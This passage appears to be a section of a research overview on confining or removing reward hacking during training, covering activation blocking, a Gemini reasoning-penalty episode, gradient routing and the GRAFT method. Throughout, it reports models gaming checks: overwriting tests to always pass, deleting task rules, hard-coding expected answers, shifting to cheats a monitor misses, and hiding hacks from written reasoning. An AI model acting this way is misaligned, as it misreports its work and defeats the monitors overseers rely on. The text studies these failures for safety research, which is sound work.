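where $d$ is the direction the engineer knows about and $e$ is one at right angles to it that nobody has noticed. If the data reward a higher $s$, a training step moves $h$ by 0.8 units along $d$ for every 0.6 along $e$, and $s$ rises by $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If the engineer blocks $d$, the same step raises $s$ by only $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Cheating then grows at about a third of its former speed, but it still grows as long as the data reward it. An engineer who stopped training early would think the block had worked. A delay like this may be why Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty seemed to hold for the first pass through the data.

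Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues more generally that if the data imply that a model should learn a concept, removing one direction for it from the weight updates will eventually fail. The essay gives no measurements to support this claim, but Nadaf's result from restricting the weights fits it well. Nadaf's result from projecting the activations is harder to reconcile with it, because misalignment did not return on a second pass through the data. The projection may have blocked every route that was easy to learn, and the model might have learned a harder one in a longer run or from data that rewarded the trait more strongly.

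Goodfire also describes a case in which a model did not learn to evade the probe used in its training. The company used a probe for hallucinations (invented facts) as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for a low probe score on its own activations can teach it to change those activations while still inventing facts. Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training could not change. The trained model hallucinated less, and the probe could still detect its remaining hallucinations. This is encouraging, but it is easier to determine whether a claim is invented than whether a model had a bad motive for making it.

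### A penalty on written reasoning

Google described an accidental test of how a penalty affects a model that writes out its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty meant for shortcuts also covered the model's written thoughts. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

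During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. A developer who read only the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If hacking itself grew by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the penalty did little to reduce even the hacking that the model mentioned, and most of the change was in how often the model mentioned its hacks.

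The report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The penalty applied to expressions of the disposition, but training still rewarded shortcuts. Alexander Matt Turner had warned of the same problem in a 2024 talk, *Gradient Routing*, arguing that penalising a model for showing a capability can give it an incentive to hide the capability but keep it. Turner's team proposed letting the model learn the unwanted capability and controlling where in the network it was learned.

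### Gradient routing

During training, an algorithm calculates the gradient, which tells it how to change each weight to reduce the error on an example. Normally every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made this depend on the example. In the simplest form, each example $x$ comes with a mask $m(x)$ that is 1 for the weights it may change and 0 for the rest:

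$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, m(x) \odot \nabla L(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The whole network still processes the example, and only the learning is confined.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, across 13 layers. After training, that entry was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not confined the learning from those words. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network specialises in something, related learning tends to collect there too.

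Absorption would matter a great deal for an unwanted drive, because nobody can label every example of it. If a developer deletes the labelled examples, the model can still learn the drive from the rest. With absorption, some of that learning would end up in the confined part. Cloud and colleagues tested this by routing stories about forests into extra neurons, then deleting those neurons. When only part of the data was labelled, this removed the model's ability to handle such stories better than filtering the data did.

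*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to dangerous knowledge by adding a separate module for each sensitive subject. Anthropic explains that when the model processes a text on virology, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but training updates only the virology module. Developers can then delete the module or keep it for users they trust. This approach suits knowledge because texts about virology are fairly easy to identify. Reward hacking is harder to label because the model produces new examples throughout training, and some look honest.

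### How GRAFT confines reward hacking

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted gradient routing to reward hacking. Their version, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), assumes that developers have a flawed reward and a monitor that catches some of the cheating but has blind spots.

1. The developers freeze the original weights and add two groups of new neurons to every MLP layer. The *retain* group is for wanted behaviour, and the *forget* group is for unwanted behaviour.
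2. The model attempts tasks with both groups switched on and earns the usual reward, even when it cheats.
3. The monitor flags the attempts in which it detects cheating.
4. Unflagged attempts update both groups. Flagged attempts update only the forget group.
5. In between, the model practises with the forget group switched off, usually on separate "anchor" tasks that offer no chance to cheat. These attempts update only the retain group, so that it learns to work alone.
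6. After training, the developers delete the forget group.

If $\ell$ is the training loss for one attempt, the gradients for the two groups on the main tasks are

$$g_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell, \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla \ell$$

The factor of 2 makes up for the updates that the retain group misses. Without it, training would reinforce detected cheating less than undetected cheating, so the monitor would indirectly become part of the reward.

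The averages need a similar correction. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task. Suppose the model cheats twice, scoring 1 each time, and makes two honest attempts, scoring 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts count as +0.25 and −0.75, and the retain group gets more discouragement than encouragement. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average. If both cheats are flagged, the average is 0.5, and the honest attempts count as +0.5 and −0.5.

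GRAFT gives the same reward for cheating whether or not the monitor flags it. The usual alternative is to subtract reward from flagged attempts, but then cheating that the monitor misses earns more reward than cheating it flags, so the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### Results from 135 million to 32 billion weights

The smallest model, SmolLM2 with 135 million weights, learned six toy tasks. In one, it answered simple questions such as what colour a banana is. Answers to colour questions earned a bonus for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor could detect all of these except "indeed". When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" every time. Across the six tasks, models trained with penalties or filtering cheated almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect.

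With GRAFT, the models kept using both detectable and undetectable tricks during training. After the researchers deleted the forget group, both kinds fell to lower rates than with any other method, and the models were still better at the intended tasks than before training. This is the best evidence that deletion can remove cheating the monitor missed. However, the researchers had trouble designing separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so in these runs the anchor practice used the same tasks with a penalty on flagged answers, which gave the retain group some training against the monitor.

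The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that reached a target, and return its solution with the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor detected. It could also cheat by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once or by substituting an easier problem, and the monitor detected neither of these.

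With a penalty, the model stopped using the first trick and deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After deletion, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before training. In a version where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In an otherwise identical run where every attempt updated both groups, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after deletion, so routing was responsible for the reduction.

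This result is weaker evidence about missed hacks than it first seems. The two tricks the monitor could not detect never became common during training, because the model was already earning its reward with the first trick. GRAFT prevented them from developing, and there was little of them for deletion to remove.

To test whether the forget group had learned more than one way to cheat, Ward and colleagues ran the trained model on two other sets of coding problems. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model cheated.

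| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRAFT | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| With both groups | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| After deleting the forget group | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On LeetCode, the model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, which had not been possible in the arithmetic game. Deleting the forget group removed this new trick too, so the group had apparently learned something broader than the trick it was trained on. That would fit with cheating being a compact drive, but both sets of problems used nearly the same format as the original game. The researchers also tried five formats that differed more. In four of them, the model with both groups cheated about as often as the starting model, and deleting the forget group also lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. Much of what the forget group had learned therefore seems to have depended on the format.

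The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned by imitation instead of reinforcement. Ward and colleagues trained it on records of stronger models working on coding tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking, and they labelled only a fifth of those. They then explicitly told each model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did. The untrained model cheated about 30% of the time, as did a model trained on the data with every example of hacking removed. A model trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time.

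Without the instruction to cheat, the comparison is much less clear. Most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. The researchers trained each model only once.

The 0% figure is also odd for a method meant to remove only what training adds, because the untrained model could already cheat when told to. GRAFT never changed the original weights, so they must still contain whatever made that possible, and the retain group must be counteracting it. In the terms used for the weight edits, GRAFT may have removed the cheating that the model learned from the records, but it only suppressed the model's earlier ability to cheat. Ward and colleagues add that developers may not even want a model that ignores an instruction to cheat.

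### Why it may work, and when it fails

Ward and colleagues suggest three ways GRAFT could keep missed hacks out of the retain group. A model that already cheats in detectable ways gains less from discovering undetectable ones, as in the arithmetic game. The forget group may also make all cheating likely, so that a missed hack has high probability and changes the retain group little. In a simple model of imitation learning, an example to which the network already gives probability $p$ changes the weights in proportion to $1 - p$, so raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the change to a ninth. Finally, the forget group may absorb what is learned from missed hacks, as the entry for California did with Oregon.

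The researchers have little evidence on which of the last two matters. In the 32B experiment, GRAFT outperformed a method that first trains a forget group on the labelled hacks and then freezes it. If making cheating unsurprising were enough, that method should have done about as well. But when the researchers looked for absorption in toy tasks, the updates to the two groups did not clearly differ in size.

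The method fails when the model cheats all the time. In a variant of a toy number-sorting task, the model could not easily detect where cheating would be rewarded, so it tried to cheat everywhere and left no honest attempts for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it gave the model an incentive to try honest work. Useful skills can also end up in the forget group, because unflagged attempts update both groups. Deleting the forget group then destroys those skills. Without anchor practice, performance on two of the six toy tasks fell almost to zero.

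Inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor during training, did as well as GRAFT in a version of the arithmetic game where only half the problems allowed cheating. When every problem allowed it, models trained with inoculation prompting cheated more and solved fewer problems than those trained with GRAFT. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which they knew penalties would backfire, and they do not claim to know how often this happens in practice. Their reinforcement learning monitors were simple rules, whereas large developers would more likely use a language model, whose mistakes would be harder to describe and perhaps harder for the model being trained to exploit.

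### What has to be in place beforehand

Every method in this section requires someone to know what to look for before the drive forms. Nadaf had to choose recklessness as the trait before writing the two descriptions of the speaker. Casademunt and colleagues needed a model that already showed the unwanted behaviour. GRAFT requires a monitor that detects at least some forms of the behaviour, and those forms must be similar enough to the rest for the forget group to cover both.

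Some of the labelling may be unnecessary. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to set up the two groups with a steering vector, so that cheating and honest updates would separate by themselves. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it. Making the steering vector still required invented pairs of cheating and honest examples, so someone had to have the behaviour in mind first.

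The developer also needs control of the training. Somebody who downloads a finished model can ablate directions or edit weights, but cannot choose which weights its past training examples were allowed to change. If nobody routed those updates, whatever the model learned from them is in the ordinary weights with everything else, and there is no forget group to delete. Adding a forget group afterwards would confine only what the model learns from then on.

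A company that discovers a drive in its own model can also return to a snapshot from before the drive appeared and repeat the training with a monitor for that behaviour. The company has to pay for the training again, and it needs to have kept an early enough snapshot. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more and more over the course of a run. When a change is that gradual, it may be hard to tell which snapshots predate the drive.
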